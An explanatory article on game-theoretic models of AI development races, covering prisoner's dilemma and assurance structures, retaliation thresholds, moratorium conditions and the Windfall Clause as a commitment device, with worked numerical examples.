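# Commitment devices and cooperative mechanisms for slowing AI races

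## Why do AI developers race when all of them would gain from slowing down?

An AI race is a competition in which companies or states develop artificial intelligence faster, or with fewer precautions, than they would if their rivals held back too. Researchers have proposed slowing such races through promises to share the winnings, mergers between rival projects, trades of technology for restraint, pauses that bind each party only while the others comply, inspections, licences and fines. Most of these proposals are based on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

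In 2026, leaders and employees of the leading AI companies began to describe their own position in the same terms. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing development. They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any company from slowing down alone. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told reporters that pacing the technology is "in everyone's interest". Dario Amodei, the head of its competitor Anthropic, called for a slowdown that September and warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom.

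Anthropic had already acted on this reasoning. Earlier versions of its safety policy committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet some of the industry-wide recommendations anyway, but says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. If one developer paused while others pressed on with weak safeguards, Anthropic argues, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This argument would also be convenient for a company that wanted to keep racing. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports a second justification, that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason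 not to declare that a model had crossed a danger threshold, since doing so would trigger burdensome measures or even a pause.

Not everyone accepts that all parties would gain from slowing down. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* notes that President Trump rejected a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China, and Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI. The two models below assume that restraint would bring a shared gain and explain why the parties might still fail to achieve it.

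### Pause or advance

The simplest model has two parties with one choice each. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies it to two states, a leader that is ahead in AI capability and a laggard that is behind. Each either pauses the research that makes its systems stronger or advances. For either state there are four possible outcomes, and each has a letter:

- **C**, mutual restraint: both pause.
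- **T**, unanswered breakout: this state secretly advances while its rival pauses and does not respond.
- **R**, contested race: both advance.
- **S**, waiting: this state pauses while its rival advances.

Gan gives each outcome a payoff, which is its overall value to a state. Survival is worth 1 to each state. Control over the new technology is worth another 4, which the two states split equally unless one advances alone and takes it all. The chance of catastrophe is 0.1 if neither advances, 0.2 if one does and 0.4 if both do, and after a catastrophe both survival and control are worth 0. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2, whatever happens afterwards. A state's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe multiplied by the value it would then receive, minus the cost of advancing or pausing.

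| Outcome for one state | Chance of no catastrophe | Value that survives | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T: advances alone | 0.8 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| C: both pause | 0.9 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| R: both advance | 0.6 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| S: waits while the rival advances | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Set out as a game, with the leader's payoff first in each cell, the same numbers look like this:

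| | Laggard pauses | Laggard advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

If the laggard pauses, the leader gets 2.5 by pausing too and 3.2 by advancing. If the laggard advances, the leader gets 0.6 by pausing and 1.0 by advancing. Advancing is therefore better for the leader in both cases. The laggard faces the same payoffs, so both advance and each gets 1.0, although each would have gotten 2.5 if both had paused. Of the 1.5 that each loses, 0.9 comes from the higher risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from the cost of development.

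Any payoffs with T above C, C above R, and R above S produce this result, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. In Gan's example, the value of control creates this ordering. A state that breaks out of a mutual pause raises its expected value from control from 1.8 to 3.2, while its costs rise by 0.6 and its expected survival value falls by 0.1. This leaves it 0.7 better off and its rival 1.9 worse off. A state that answers a rival's advance recovers 1.2 in expected value from control but takes on 0.8 more in cost and danger. Each move benefits the state that makes it but harms the other state by more.

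The numbers are illustrative. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and the model covers a single round of decisions, so neither side can retaliate later. Even the ordering of the payoffs depends on the inputs. If the chance of catastrophe in a two-sided race were above about 0.53 instead of 0.4, advancing in response to a rival's advance would no longer be the better choice. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, treat the prisoner's dilemma as only one of several games that rival states might be playing, and find that mutual pausing becomes stable once governments consider losing control bad enough.

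An outcome is stable, or an equilibrium, when no party can gain by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium is not necessarily a good outcome, and a game can have more than one. Roussel and colleagues give the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather be together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, even though one friend would have preferred the other shop. Gan's pause-or-advance game has only one equilibrium, in which both states advance. Both would be better off if both paused, but that outcome is not an equilibrium because either state could then raise its payoff from 2.5 to 3.2 by advancing.

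This is why a bare promise to pause achieves so little. After two states exchange promises, each still compares 3.2 with 2.5 and knows that the other is doing the same. A commitment device makes a party's promise believable by changing its later options or payoffs. For example, the party might put down a deposit that it forfeits if it breaks its word. An agreement is self-enforcing if keeping it is in each party's own interest, with no court or other authority to compel them. When an agreement isn't self-enforcing, companies in one country can rely on courts and regulators, but rival states mostly cannot.

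### How much safety to give up

In Gan's game, developers either show restraint or don't, and each outcome carries a fixed chance of catastrophe. In practice, developers also choose how carefully to build. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) had already modeled this idea in *Racing to the Precipice*.

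Each team in the model has a random capability between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is also the probability that the AI works as intended. The winner gets 1 if it does, and everyone gets 0 if it doesn't.

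When a rival wins safely, a loser's payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity, which measures how bad a rival's victory is for the loser. Enmity ranges from 0, where a rival's victory is as good as the loser's own, to 1, where it is as bad as disaster. It is similar to the value of control in Gan's game, since both measure how much a party minds coming second.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, restate the model and concentrate on the case in which every firm knows every other firm's capability. In equilibrium the most capable firm wins, and its safety is:

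**winner's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1**

where the lead is the gap in capability between the first firm and the second.

An example with two firms, whose capabilities are 1.5 and 1.3 and whose enmity is 0.5, shows where this rule comes from. If the leader adopts complete safety, it scores 0.5. The laggard can then win by setting its own safety just below 0.8, for an expected payoff of almost 0.8, whereas letting the leader win would bring it only 0.5. The leader therefore cuts precautions until the laggard no longer gains by undercutting it, which happens when the leader's safety is 0.4. The leader now scores 1.1, and the laggard could beat that only with safety below 0.2, for a payoff below 0.2. Conceding would bring it half of 0.4, or 0.2. The leader's safety now equals its lead, 0.2, divided by enmity, 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

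Both firms end up worse off than if they had both adopted complete safety. The leader's expected payoff is 0.4 and the laggard's is 0.2, when they could have been 1 and 0.5. The leader would still have won with complete safety, by 0.5 to 0.3. It gives up its precautions only because the laggard would otherwise overtake it, and the laggard cannot credibly promise not to.

Larger leads make for safer races. To find the overall danger, Armstrong and colleagues average over all the leads that chance might produce. For n firms, with a maximum capability at least as large as enmity, Bova and colleagues give the result as:

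**disaster risk = 1 − μ ÷ [e(n + 1)] + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ ÷ [e(n + 1)μⁿ]**

When the maximum capability is smaller than enmity, the last term drops out. With two firms, enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 2, the formula becomes 1 − 1.333 + 0.5625, or about 23%. Bova and colleagues chose these settings to represent a typical race, "neither especially safe nor especially dangerous". Before the firms learn their capabilities, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of about 0.58, compared with 0.75 if both were completely safe.

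The risk is sensitive to the inputs. Raising enmity to 1 increases it to about 42%. Keeping enmity at 0.5 but having five firms in the race increases it to about 45%, because the two leading firms tend to be closer in capability when more firms compete. The maximum capability represents how much skill matters relative to cutting corners. Maximum capability and enmity affect the risk only through their ratio, so halving the first increases the risk as much as doubling the second.

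The model is better evidence of which changes make a race more or less dangerous than of how dangerous a real race would be, so the 23% should not be read as a forecast. In the model, maximum capability has no real-world unit, every firm feels the same enmity towards every other, and only the winner's carelessness can cause a disaster.

### What a mechanism can change

A mechanism for slowing a race can act on the prize, on what the parties know, or on the penalty for advancing.

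Shrinking the prize means narrowing the gap between winning and losing. If control is worth 2 in Gan's game instead of 4, with everything else unchanged, an unanswered breakout and mutual restraint both yield 1.6, so a developer gains nothing by abandoning mutual restraint. In the safety race, cutting enmity from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers the risk of disaster from 23% to 12%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals could reduce enmity by sharing technology, merging into joint projects or agreeing on common aims. A promise to share the winnings also narrows the gap between winning and losing.

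More information can make a race more or less dangerous, depending on what it is about. Knowledge of capabilities tends to make the safety race worse, because a firm that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut precautions. In the two-firm race with enmity 0.5 and maximum capability 2, the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give no risk if neither firm knows any capability, including its own. The risk is about 19% if each firm knows only its own capability, and 23% if both firms know both. Knowledge of conduct can make breaking out less attractive. A state that discovers a breakout in time can restart its own program, which leaves the state that broke out with the contested race, worth 1.0, instead of the 3.2 it hoped for. An inspector who visits a rival's data centers may well learn about both its capabilities and its conduct.

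In Gan's example, any certain penalty above 0.7 makes pausing the better choice whatever the rival does. If a party expects to escape punishment half the time, the penalty must exceed 1.4. A court can impose such a fine on a company, but two states have no court above them, so the penalty must be something the injured state would want to carry out for its own sake. Restarting meets that condition in this example, because it is worth 1.0 to the injured state and continuing to wait is worth 0.6.

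## When does an agreement to slow down hold without outside enforcement?

In Gan's game, the threat to restart after a rival's breach is believable because the other side does better by restarting than by waiting. The threat deters cheating only if the race continues long enough for the restart to hurt the cheater. An agreement can also hold without any threat if advancing alone is so dangerous that neither side wants to do it, even while the other pauses.

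### Punishing a cheat by returning to the race

Suppose the two states play Gan's game repeatedly, and each pauses until either one advances, then advances in every later round. Game theorists call this rule a grim trigger. Whether it works depends on the discount factor, δ, which is how much a state values a payoff next round relative to the same payoff now. If δ is 0.9, the state values next round's payoff 90% as much. The discount factor is lower for a government that is impatient or expects to be out of office soon.

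A state that keeps the agreement gets C in every round, worth C ÷ (1 − δ) in total. A state that cheats gets T once and R from then on, worth T + δR ÷ (1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

**δ ≥ (T − C) ÷ (T − R)**

With Gan's payoffs of 3.2, 2.5 and 1.0, this is 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 0.32.

This threshold is low. If a round is the time the other side needs to notice a breach and respond, a government that values next year's payoffs at 90% of this year's would meet the threshold even if each round lasted ten years. The calculation assumes the payoffs recur every round, although a catastrophe would end the game. Accounting for that changes the threshold by less than 0.01.

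*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds an even weaker requirement for two companies that can watch each other continuously. Each company chooses a speed of development, from a full stop to a maximum. Its profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and if either company's capability gets ahead of it, both companies risk a disaster that would end all profits. Up to a certain level of risk, the grim trigger sustains permanent pacing, in which both companies keep level with safety research, as long as both prefer that to racing. They don't have to meet a separate patience requirement because a company that cheats gains nothing before its rival responds, though a delay in seeing the rival's progress weakens the threat.

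### When one round can decide the race

Both versions of the threat depend on the injured side still being able to compete after a breach. In the companies' case, a firm that gets ahead earns more, but its rival stays in business and can keep racing. With AI, a breakout might give one side a lead that the other could never close, for example if the new systems sped up research or disabled the rival's program. The other side could then no longer punish the breach.

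An example of the author's own, with numbers chosen only for illustration, shows how much this matters. Take a discount factor of 0.9 and Gan's payoffs. Keeping the agreement forever is worth 2.5 ÷ 0.1, or 25. Cheating once and racing ever after is worth 3.2 + 9, or 12.2, so the agreement holds easily. Now suppose that a round of cheating has a chance q of deciding the race for good, and that a decisive win is worth 50 in total. Cheating is then worth

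**50q + 12.2(1 − q)**

which exceeds 25 once q is above about 34%. At 20% the agreement still holds, since cheating is worth only 19.8. If a decisive win were worth 100 instead of 50, the agreement would fail at about 15%.

More patience barely helps, because a more patient state also puts more value on the future benefits of winning. A win worth 50 is equivalent to receiving 5 in every round, and 5 is the combined value of survival and undivided control in Gan's table. If the discount factor rises to 0.99 and the win still brings 5 a round, the agreement fails at 37%, and no amount of patience can raise that limit above 37.5%.

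An agreement also unravels if both sides know the finishing date. In the last round, neither side has future cooperation to protect, so both advance. Because both expect this, neither gains by holding back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An uncertain date prevents this, but the threat of retaliation still weakens as the parties come to believe that the end is near.

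Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that states may overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes rivals more likely to race. If they are right, the repeated game is a better model than the example with a decisive win. But whether an agreement holds depends on what governments believe, and a government will still cheat if it wrongly expects a breakout to be decisive.

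### When advancing alone is too dangerous

The second route changes the payoff from cheating itself. With Gan's prize of 5, development cost of 0.8 and a chance of catastrophe p, the payoff from advancing alone is

**T = 5(1 − p) − 0.8**

Once p rises from Gan's 0.2 to above 0.34, T falls below the 2.5 from mutual restraint. (The match with the 34% in the previous example is a coincidence.) If a lone advance is as dangerous as a two-sided race, at 0.4, the payoffs are:

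| | Laggard pauses | Laggard advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.4, 2.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 2.2, 0.4 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Pausing is now the best reply to a pause, but advancing is still the best reply to an advance, so there are two equilibria, one where both sides pause and one where both race. This is an assurance game, in which each side will cooperate if it is confident that the other will too.

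*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) has this structure, which it calls a trust dilemma. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that adding cumulative existential risk to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

Industry leaders have described preferences that fit an assurance game. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote his answer, "I think so", and report that Amodei agreed. This is weak evidence of an assurance game, because someone in a prisoner's dilemma also prefers a mutual pause to a mutual race, and would have an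 incentive to call for a pause while planning to cheat.

The model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can produce both structures, depending on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh measure that danger with a single hazard rate. In one example, a company's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety research moves at half the companies' top speed. Pacing cannot last if the hazard rate is below 0.5. Pacing and racing are both equilibria between 0.5 and 1.0, and a permanent race is no longer an equilibrium above 1.0. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because it lets companies that pace themselves grow faster, and this effect outweighs the reduction in the danger of racing.

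### The moratorium model

Roussel and colleagues ask how bad losing control of superintelligence would have to be for a moratorium to serve each state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing. A state that pauses can still win, though more slowly, and the superintelligence it builds is certain to be safe. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15% chance that everyone loses control.

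A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. W plays the same role as enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' safety race. The harm from losing control, D, can be any size, whereas in the safety race disaster was never worse than the worst possible defeat.

A state's chance of winning depends on the gap in capability and on σ, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. When both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap/σ)), which is 50% when they are level and 88% when the gap is 0.2 and σ is 0.1. Racing while the rival pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^B, where B is 0.15 ÷ σ. If σ is 0.1 and the states are level, racing against a paused rival raises a state's odds from even to about 4.5 to 1.

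Each state then has two thresholds. If k is its rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, the state prefers to pause alongside a paused rival when

**D ≥ Wk(1 − e^(−B)) ÷ 0.15 − 1**

and prefers to pause even against a racing rival when

**D ≥ 0.85Wk(e^B − 1) ÷ 0.15 − 1**

Both formulas weigh the extra chance of winning that racing brings against the extra chance of disaster. For two states that are level, they give:

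| Winner's advantage, W | Uncertainty, σ | Mutual pause is stable when D is above | Mutual race stops being stable when D is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in an assurance game, where each pauses only if it expects the other to pause. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. A smaller prize for winning, or more doubt about how to win, makes a moratorium easier to sustain.

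With a gap of 0.2 between the leader and the laggard, and the other inputs as in the first row, the leader pauses once D exceeds about 1.4, whatever the laggard does. The laggard keeps racing to overtake the leader until D reaches about 3.6. Above 3.6 both pause, and a mutual race is no longer an equilibrium.

Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, including data from over 2,700 respondents, 38% to 51% of whom gave disasters on this scale at least a 10% chance. The figure also sets how much speed a state gains by racing. Raising it to 30% in the first row lowers the threshold for a stable mutual pause to 0.6 but raises to about 21 the point at which a mutual race stops being stable. In this model, more dangerous racing is also faster, which makes it harder to stand aside while a rival races.

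The assumption most favorable to a moratorium is that a paused state's AI is certain to be safe. A real moratorium could end with the safety problem unsolved, which would make pausing less attractive. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The states choose only once, agree on the danger and have no internal politics, and the contest ends as soon as one state succeeds. The model also leaves out any middle course between racing and pausing, as well as third states, which they expect would make a moratorium harder. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

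Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible, citing open letters, opinion polls and the founding of government AI safety institutes since 2023. This evidence shows that concern has grown, but not that any government would give up an advantage because of it. They themselves conclude that competition still dominates.

### Disagreement about the danger

When the two sides disagree about the risk, the less worried side decides the outcome of a single round. Suppose the leader puts the risk of a lone advance at 40% and the laggard puts it at 20%. The laggard expects 3.2 from advancing against a paused leader, so it advances. The leader foresees this and advances too, because it expects 1.0 from advancing and only 0.4 from pausing. The agreement can hold if play is repeated, because the laggard will pause if its discount factor is at least 0.32 and it believes the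 leader would retaliate.

Two governments could also agree on the odds but weigh them differently. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that states treat falling behind as certain and immediate, and catastrophe as uncertain and distant, so universal acceleration is the only equilibrium. Fear of falling behind cannot produce this result alone. It makes pausing riskier by lowering S, the payoff from waiting while a rival advances. But whatever the value of S, mutual pausing remains an equilibrium as long as C, the payoff when both pause, is at least as large as T, the payoff from advancing while a rival pauses. For racing to be the only equilibrium, governments must also discount the catastrophe so heavily that they would prefer to advance even if they knew their rival had paused.

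An experiment suggests that people may respond less to danger than these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 participants who chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 but added to that player's risk of a setback, which was capped at 10%, 60% or 90%. Participants chose the unsafe option just as often with a 90% cap as with a 60% one, contrary to the researchers' preregistered prediction. They were more likely to choose it when they had fallen behind or when their opponent had just chosen it.

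These last two patterns come from exploratory analysis. The setback hit only the player who took the risk, so the experiment does not test how people respond to a shared catastrophe. A trigger strategy requires players to be ready to answer one unsafe choice with another, but that readiness could also start a race by accident.

### Threats too dangerous to carry out

The danger that discourages a state from advancing first can also discourage retaliation. If a two-sided race carries more than a 53% risk, the other state does better by waiting than by retaliating, and a cheat who understood this could get the payoff of 3.2 without fearing retaliation. Gan finds the same problem in a scenario where an immediate race carries an 80% risk. The leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout, so no amount of monitoring deters one. Safety research during the pause makes the threat of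 retaliation credible again after about six months, because it makes a race more survivable.

Even a credible threat of permanent racing can be doubted, since both sides would gain by forgiving the breach and returning to the pause. A shorter punishment is easier to believe. With Gan's original payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, one round of racing followed by a return to the pause is enough to deter cheating, because the side that cheats gains 0.7 but loses 1.35 in present value.

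### Reaching the better equilibrium

Even when a mutual pause is an equilibrium, the parties may not reach it. In the assurance game above, a state that pauses loses 0.6 if its rival advances, while a state that advances loses 0.3 if its rival pauses. Pausing is therefore worthwhile only if a state is at least two-thirds confident that its rival will too. If the chance of catastrophe from any advance were 50% instead of 40%, one-third confidence would be enough.

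Slowing down to set an example may not help. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, both companies would be better off if both slowed down, but each expects the other to race. A leader that slows down anyway earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit flow, compared with 0.3448 if it races, so it keeps racing even though the difference is small.

*Racing to Ruin* describes how a race can end without outside enforcement when stopping is permanent and immediately visible. In its model, danger comes only from advancing the technology, and beyond a certain point a company whose rival has stopped would rather stop too. Each company therefore knows that if it stops at that point, its rival will see this and follow, so development goes no further in any equilibrium.

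Companies may still stop late. In one of the paper's examples, companies whose market shares do not depend on capability stop after about 1.0 unit of development, where the hazard rate is 0.3. When shares do depend on capability, they stop after about 3.5 units, where the hazard rate is 0.8.

This solution requires both fast detection and trust. If companies learn of a stop too slowly, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium again. Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that suspect their rival is a type that never stops, in a setting where two rational companies would both prefer to stop immediately. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria, and faster detection can at first make disaster harder to avoid because each company is tempted to wait until the other has stopped. Pledges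 that take effect only if others join also aim to spare each side the risk of going first.

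## Would a promise to share the winnings make the race safer?

If the winner of the race had promised to give away most of the prize, its rivals would have less reason to overtake it. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed the best-known promise of this kind as a way to spread the benefits of AI. A company that signs the clause agrees to donate part of its profits if they ever become enormous. It signs early, before anyone knows which company, if any, will earn such profits.

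O'Keefe and colleagues were mainly concerned with unemployment and inequality. Bova and colleagues later added the clause to the safety race to see whether it would also make developers more careful.

### What a signatory would owe

O'Keefe and colleagues count annual profits as a windfall once they reach about 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Because the threshold grows with the world economy, a company would not trigger the clause merely by keeping up with general growth. The proposed payments work like income tax, with a higher rate on each successive slice of pre-tax profit:

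| Profits as a share of gross world product | Share of that slice donated |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A company with profits equal to 2% of world product would donate about 10% of them. Donations would start once profits passed 0.1% of world product, so Apple, which earned about 0.06% in 2018, would have owed nothing. Saudi Aramco was the only company above 0.1%, and O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had reached 1%. The small payments due between 0.1% and 1% would get a signatory used to paying and help show in court that it had meant to be bound.

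The proposal does not specify who would receive the money but outlines three options. Experts could run a fund that makes grants to the most cost-effective projects, a trust could treat every living person as an equal beneficiary, or an oversight body could pay teams to apply AI to the United Nations' development goals.

### The legal case

Directors must act in their company's interests, so shareholders might sue over a promise to give away billions. O'Keefe and colleagues focus on Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Courts there usually defer to directors' business judgment but expect donations to be reasonable. As a guide, they use the limit on tax-deductible gifts, which is 10% of taxable income. In the only Delaware case on this point, the courts upheld a gift that one side valued at 7% of the company's net income and the other at 15% to 17%.

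A company that triggered the clause could owe far more than that. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing, as it would a grant of stock options. In 2005, when Facebook had been valued at only $100 million, it granted Mark Zuckerberg options that eventually brought him over $5.3 billion before tax. The grant looks absurd in hindsight but was probably reasonable at the time.

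Their example is a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. It would then owe $488 billion a year. Discounted at 10% a year, the expected cost in 2019 was $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. (The calculation takes a tenth off the value for each year of waiting. The more usual method, dividing by 1.1 for each year, gives about $1.1 billion.)

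The promise looks cheap because the windfall is unlikely and far away. If the company had a 20% chance of the same profits starting in ten years, the cost calculated by the original method would be about $340 billion. A board would find that much harder to defend as a reasonable donation. A company that expected to win would also be less willing to sign, a problem O'Keefe and colleagues recognize, and they describe the project as time-sensitive.

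They argue that the clause would be binding once signed. If the recipients accept duties in return, such as setting up programs and publicizing the donations, it is an ordinary contract. If they promise nothing, American courts may still enforce it, because the law treats pledges to charity favorably. Shareholders would have three years from the signing to challenge it. A court would also be reluctant to block payments later, since that would harm recipients who had done nothing wrong.

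### How a pledge changes the race

Bova and colleagues describe a clause with two numbers. The pledged share, τ, is the part of the prize that the winner gives away. Donation enmity, d, measures how bad it is for a firm when money goes to the clause's chosen causes, from 0 (as good as keeping it) to 1 (as bad as disaster). If the AI is safe, the payoffs are:

**winner = 1 − τd**

**loser = (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − d)**

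where e is the enmity between firms. Winner and loser value the donated part equally, so only the part the winner keeps gives anyone a reason to race. Enmity therefore shrinks to

**effective enmity = e(1 − τ) ÷ (1 − τd)**

and the winner's safety is its lead divided by this smaller number, up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose the two firms from the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, have a donation enmity of 0.3. The payoffs below include the chance of disaster.

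| Pledged share | Effective enmity | Winner's safety | Winner's payoff | Loser's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 25% | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| 68% | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

At 68%, effective enmity has fallen to the size of the lead, so the laggard no longer gains by forcing the leader to cut precautions. The leader gives up a fifth of the value of winning but removes a 60% chance of losing everything. With a larger pledge, the leader would give up more without making the AI any safer.

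The brackets that O'Keefe and colleagues proposed are much weaker than this. A winner with profits of 2% of world product would pay about 10% of those profits, which in this race raises safety only from 0.40 to 0.43. Even if its profits equaled the whole world product, it would pay only 47% of them, and safety would be 0.65. O'Keefe and colleagues designed the brackets to keep signatories competitive and willing to sign, so a clause meant to stop a dangerous race would have to take a larger share of profits.

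### Which clauses would firms join?

If a clause took effect as soon as one firm signed, the others could benefit without giving anything up. Bova and colleagues avoid this by assuming an assurance contract, in which the clause binds nobody until every competitor has signed. Each firm then only has to compare a race in which everyone has pledged with one in which nobody has.

With an early clause, firms decide before they know their capabilities. The lead might turn out to be tiny, so only a 100% pledge guarantees full safety. Every firm can then expect a payoff of 1 − d, where d is donation enmity, whether it wins or loses. In the typical two-firm race, with enmity of 0.5 and maximum capability of 2, the expected payoff without a clause is about 0.58, so firms would join as long as donation enmity is below about 0.42.

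Firms will accept a less appealing clause when the race is more dangerous. With five firms, the expected payoff without a clause drops to about 0.33, and they would accept donation enmity of up to 0.67. This is higher than their enmity towards each other, so they would join even if they would rather a rival kept the money than have it go to the clause's causes. They would do so only because racing without the clause has become much worse. Bova and colleagues warn policymakers against making a race more dangerous to encourage signatures, since the negotiations might fail.

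With a late clause, firms already know each other's capabilities and can choose a pledge that fits the lead. The leader's favorite is the smallest pledge that brings full safety, which is 68% in the worked case. It would accept such a clause as long as

**d ≤ 1 ÷ (1 + s)**

where s is its safety without a clause. In the worked case the limit is 0.71. The limit never falls below 0.5 unless the leader is already completely safe, in which case any clause that costs it something makes it worse off.

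Bova and colleagues compare the two kinds of clause and conclude that an early one is credible because firms would rarely want to abandon it during the race. Their formulas only partly support this. Suppose two firms in the typical race have pledged everything and donation enmity is 0.3. The leader expects 0.7 under the clause, so it would prefer no clause whenever its safety without one would be above 0.7. That happens when its lead is more than 0.35, as it is in about two-thirds of such races.

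These departures would do limited damage because the leaders who want to leave would be fairly safe anyway. If they all left and the rest honored the clause, the risk of disaster would still fall from 23% to about 2%.

### Would the winner pay?

A firm that stays in the clause until the race ends still has to hand over the money. In the worked case, a winner that has built safe AI gets 0.80 if it pays and 1 if it keeps everything. The pledge benefits the leader during the race by making the laggard less desperate, but the laggard can't take that benefit back if the leader then refuses to pay.

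If the laggard expects this, the pledge has no effect and safety returns to 0.40. Doubt also weakens the pledge, because payoffs in the model depend on the share that firms expect the winner to donate. A 68% pledge that firms think has an even chance of being paid works like a 34% pledge and raises safety only to 0.54. A pledge of the entire prize would bring full safety only if firms thought the winner was at least 68% likely to pay.

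Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner may renege and may be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. They answer that firms have a powerful incentive to find credible ways to commit, because they have so much to gain from a working clause. But that incentive does not by itself make a promise credible.

The clause therefore relies on courts. O'Keefe and colleagues have reasonable answers to the simpler ways of avoiding payment. A signatory could not hide profits in a subsidiary if the clause covered the whole corporate group. It would gain little by selling its AI to a company that had not signed, because the sale price would count as profit. It also could not lawfully pay the money to shareholders first, because dividends may come only from what is left after liabilities.

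O'Keefe and colleagues are less confident that a company could be made to pay if it openly defied its promise. Such a company would be among the most powerful organizations in the world, and might bribe or threaten the people enforcing the promise. They suggest choosing courts with a wide reach, giving the recipients part ownership of the company, and giving them access to any AI that would help the company in litigation. These measures would help only while the courts still had power over the company.

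A signatory might also escape its promise without defying anyone. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* argues that, under English law, breaking the agreement would often be cheaper than keeping it. Suppose a developer close to a breakthrough breaches the clause by licensing its technology to an outside company for a lump sum. If the buyer acted in good faith, a court would not undo the deal, so the intended recipients could claim only damages. They would have to prove that they had lost a share of a future windfall, which a skeptical judge might dismiss as "remote speculation".

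The developer can then either pay its full share of future profits or refuse and perhaps pay some of it after a lawsuit. The post suggests several fixes. The contract could let a panel of experts set the damages, although the developer would push for experts who doubted that a windfall was coming. It could state that both sides regard a windfall as a real possibility, but a court might strike that out as a disguised penalty. Promising unique shares might work better than promising cash, because English courts are more willing to order a company to deliver something that money cannot replace.

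A law student wrote the post and recommended getting a barrister's opinion, and the analysis covers only England. The post's argument about speculative losses applies mainly to a breach before the profits arrive. Once a signatory has reported a windfall, the sum it owes is easy to calculate but hard to collect. Putting money or shares out of the company's reach beforehand would reduce both problems.

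### Who controls the donations?

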